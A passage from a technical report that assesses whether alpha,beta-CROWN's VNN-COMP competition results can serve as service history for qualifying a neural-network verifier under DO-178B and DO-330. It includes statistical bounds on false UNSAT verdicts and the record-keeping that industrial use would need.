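Ferrell and Ferrell report that applicants had made limited use of service history by 2002, because they found it hard to show that their data were relevant and sufficient. An industry committee discussed minimum lengths of service for different levels of criticality but could not agree on any. Committees also drew up tables of which DO-178B objectives a good service history could replace, but the wider community did not accept them. Service history gives evidence about problem reporting and, to some degree, verification, but none about how the developers planned and built the software.

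Pothon thought in 2013 that service history claims were still very difficult for airborne software, but that tools could be different. But a public precedent for a verification tool is hard to find. Pothon says the standard allows the route from TQL-5 to TQL-4, but he gives no example from a real project.

A more established practice is to reuse a tool that an earlier project has qualified. DO-330 allows this if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new project needs the same level or a lower one. The new project then relies on the earlier project's qualification evidence, but VNN-COMP produces nothing equivalent because nobody writes operational requirements for the entrants or tests them against any.

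### The competition record against each criterion

The table applies these criteria to α,β-CROWN's record in the 2025 regular track:

| Criterion | What the competition offers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Time limits that add up to at most 96 hours | No |
| Similar purpose | Robustness and safety properties, mostly on research networks | Partly |
| Similar environment | Known machine type and public settings, which a project could copy | Partly |
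| Similar operators | The developers chose the settings themselves | No |
| Identified version | A public repository for the competition version | Yes |
| Stable configuration | New methods each year, and settings that can vary by benchmark | No |
| Normal and abnormal use | Valid files only, with no deliberate tests of malformed input | Partly |
| Problem reporting | Public results and logs, but no duty to find the cause of an error | Partly |
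| Detection of failures | Reliable for a false SAT; for a false UNSAT, it usually depends on another entrant | No |
| Error rate agreed in advance | None | No |

The 96 hours are the six-hour limit per benchmark multiplied by 16 benchmarks. The actual running time was shorter because α,β-CROWN solved many instances in seconds. The verifier also restarted for each instance, so an error that builds up over days, like the Patriot's clock drift, would not have appeared.

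Even a long competition record would have to belong to the program that the project uses. Kaulen and colleagues list two repositories for α,β-CROWN. Its team describes one as suitable only for reproducing the competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else. A project that follows this advice installs a program with no competition record of its own. The project could compare the source code of the two versions and argue that the differences don't matter, but that would require understanding the verifier in detail.

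The program also changes between competitions. For 2025 the team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input region that the verifier has already ruled out and tightens the bounds on the rest. It cut the running time by more than half on one type of problem. A mistake in the method could discard a region that still contains a counterexample, and clean results from earlier years are little evidence that the new method is free of such mistakes. Ferrell and Ferrell note that DO-178B does not specify when a change restarts the count of service time, but that a number of reliability models restart it after a major change. Adding up α,β-CROWN's results since 2021 would therefore combine the records of several different programs.

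A competition record is also harder to apply to a new project if the verifier's settings were changed for each benchmark. PyRAT's developers select different verification modes for different benchmarks, and NNV's team also adapts its approach. NeuralSAT's developers say that it runs on all the benchmarks without tuning, so on this criterion its record would transfer better.

### What 1,493 clean verdicts prove

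For 1,493 verdicts, the failure-free formula from the discussion of seeded faults gives a 95% upper bound of 0.2%, or about one wrong UNSAT in 500. This bound holds only if the organizers would have noticed every error.

They would not have. Suppose that a share q of α,β-CROWN's UNSAT verdicts is wrong, and that the competition exposes each wrong one with probability d. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − qd)¹⁴⁹³, so the results limit only the product qd to 0.2%. The bound on q is 0.2% divided by d:

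| Chance of exposing a false UNSAT (d) | Upper bound on the share that is wrong (q) | Wrong verdicts out of 1,493 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.33% | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 15 |
| 2% | 10% | 150 |
| 0% | No bound | – |

Nobody has measured d. On most benchmarks, the other entrants found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. Taking the best of them on each benchmark gives a total of 1,057, compared with 1,082 for α,β-CROWN. This mainly shows that many programs can find the same easy counterexamples, so it is weak evidence that d is high. SoundnessBench is a better guide to difficult counterexamples because it hides them deliberately. The best of the other entrants found 30 of its 50, or 60%. That figure could still be too high for other benchmarks, since developers knew SoundnessBench's answers in advance.

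The proofs are also rarely confirmed independently. Of the 1,493 UNSAT verdicts, only the 50 on SAT ReLU can be checked against answers known from the benchmark's construction. The other 1,443 depend on the verifier's own computation, though in many cases other verifiers returned the same verdict.

### Counting the trials that could have exposed a fault

Only instances whose property is violated can expose a false UNSAT, so only those should count as trials. Ferrell and Ferrell make a similar point about software that an aircraft uses only when landing. Counting all the aircraft's flight hours as service would be unreasonable, because the software is active for only a small part of them.

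The regular track had at least 1,082 known violated instances, the number on which α,β-CROWN received credit for a counterexample. Some of these may count as violated only with the small tolerance in the second 2025 scoring. α,β-CROWN returned no known false UNSAT on any of them. The upper bound on p, the share of violated instances that it would wrongly report as UNSAT, again depends on what counts as a trial:

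| Trials counted | n | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Every known violated instance | 1,082 | 0.28% |
| The same, without safeNLP | 435 | 0.69% |
| Benchmarks with at least one known violation | 15 | 18% |
| Violated instances on which the proof code ran long enough to return a false UNSAT | Unknown, probably few | Unknown |

safeNLP supplies 647 of the 1,082 instances, all on two small networks, so the number of benchmarks is a more cautious sample size.

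The last row matters most for certification, because a project relies on the proof code. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN typically returned SAT after 6.3 to 6.6 seconds, about 6.0 of which were start-up time. Many of its SAT verdicts on safeNLP took less than seven seconds. The attack probably found most of these counterexamples before the proof code had done much work. Running times alone can't confirm this, because some proofs were equally fast.

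A project can get better evidence from the 1,082 violated instances by running them again with the attack switched off, since the networks and properties are public. With a limit of 100 seconds each, this would take about 30 hours on one machine. The rerun would use the version and settings that the project intends to install, and would amount to validation by test.

### The case for partial credit

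A competition record has some strengths that a private record of use often lacks. The results are public, including the failures, and anyone can replay a counterexample. Rival teams have a reason to look for errors, since a penalty for one verifier can raise another's rank. The organizers repeat the event every year on machines of equal cost, and they run the programs themselves, so a developer cannot leave out a bad result. By contrast, Ferrell and Ferrell warn that a software vendor may count the problems it finds itself differently from those its customers report, and that users often stop reporting a problem once they have a workaround.

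These strengths justify using the record for some purposes. It can help a project decide which verifiers to test, and each penalty gives the project something to investigate in the analysis of known problems that DO-330 requires. The record is also good evidence that α,β-CROWN can read many kinds of network and that its counterexamples are usually valid. IEC 61508 allows past use and validation to support each other, so under its approach the record could supplement a test suite that the verifier has passed.

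A competition record should not reduce the number of tests for false UNSAT verdicts. It also does not help with the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4, which depends on evidence that later verification activities found nothing. VNN-COMP provides no such evidence, because nobody goes on to build and test the aircraft or car that a proof is about.

### The case against any credit

The average-pooling bug is the strongest objection to counting a competition record as service history. α,β-CROWN had a nearly clean record in the four competitions from 2021 to 2024, none of which exposed the bug that SoundnessBench revealed. A project that had accepted this record as service history and then used the verifier on a network with overlapping pooling windows could have received false proofs.

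Even a perfect record proves less than people tend to expect. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the target for the most critical aircraft functions, one failure in a billion hours. By the failure-free formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates. The same objection applies to agreement between verifiers, especially when they share a library.

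That target applies to software in flight, and a verifier runs on the ground, so a project could reasonably accept a higher failure rate. But the argument of Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applies at any rate. They show that a program that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of surviving the same period again, unless there is other evidence in its favour. For separate trials, suppose that every value of p is equally likely at the start. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n also succeed is

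(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is close to one half for large n. By this reasoning, the 1,082 violated instances of 2025 would give α,β-CROWN about a 50% chance of getting through another 1,082 like them without an error. In 2026 the organizers did count one wrong result against it in the regular track, although that might have been an invalid counterexample.

A project can start from a more favourable assumption if evidence such as a proof of the method, a review of the code or a demanding test suite justifies it. Most of the confidence then comes from that evidence, and the competition record adds little.

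### Industrial use as a source of real history

Use in engineering projects could eventually provide the service history that a competition can't. MathWorks, which helped to fund the 2025 competition, has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN in MATLAB since release R2026a. Its worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, checks that a collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The result agrees with another MathWorks example that uses a different verification method.

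The example also shows how much can change when someone uses a verifier outside the competition. It copies 17 settings from a file that α,β-CROWN's developers wrote for ACAS Xu in 2023. Those settings are meant for the competition's version of the networks, so the user first has to rescale the weights and the input limits. One setting also changes from "max" to "min" because the MathWorks networks have outputs with the opposite sign. The competition record doesn't cover any of these steps, and a mistake in one could make the verifier prove the wrong property.

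The settings would not suit every project. They make α,β-CROWN split the input region, which works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. A project verifying the camera classifier, which has 1,024 input pixels, would probably split on neurons instead and so run different code.

A published interface makes industrial use possible, but it isn't evidence of it. The number of installations would not be enough either. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a program with 10,000 copies in use, where only the ten in settings similar to the proposed one would count. They also ask whether a product shows a message when it fails, because some products keep running with wrong results and give no sign of it. A verifier that returns a false UNSAT behaves this way, so years without complaints would prove little unless someone had looked for errors.

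To build a usable history, companies would have to record the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the verifier, interface, libraries and graphics driver, with the settings file | The history applies only to that configuration |
| Every instance, including timeouts and crashes | An error rate needs the total number of runs |
| Which part of the program produced each verdict | A counterexample from the attack says little about the proof code |
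| Later checks of each UNSAT: longer attacks, a second verifier, system tests, incidents in service | These are the main chances to notice a false UNSAT |
| Every malfunction, with its cause, any way around it and the version that fixed it | ISO 26262 requires systematic collection, and a fix may restart the clock |
| Type and size of each network and property | Another project has to judge whether its own use is similar |

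As the handbook recommends, the companies should also agree on an acceptable error rate before they analyze the data. Someone would have to combine the problem reports, since some users would write to MathWorks and others to α,β-CROWN's developers.

Even with good records, most industrial instances would probably have properties that hold, so few could expose a false UNSAT. To get more that could, a company could regularly add violated instances with planted counterexamples to its normal work and run them with the attack off. It would need 299 correct verdicts on independent instances of this kind to bring the upper bound on p down to 1%, which would take 60 weeks at five a week. MATLAB has two releases a year, and if each one changed the verifier, the count would restart long before it reached 299. Three companies testing the same version at the same rate could reach 299 in 20 weeks by pooling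 their results.
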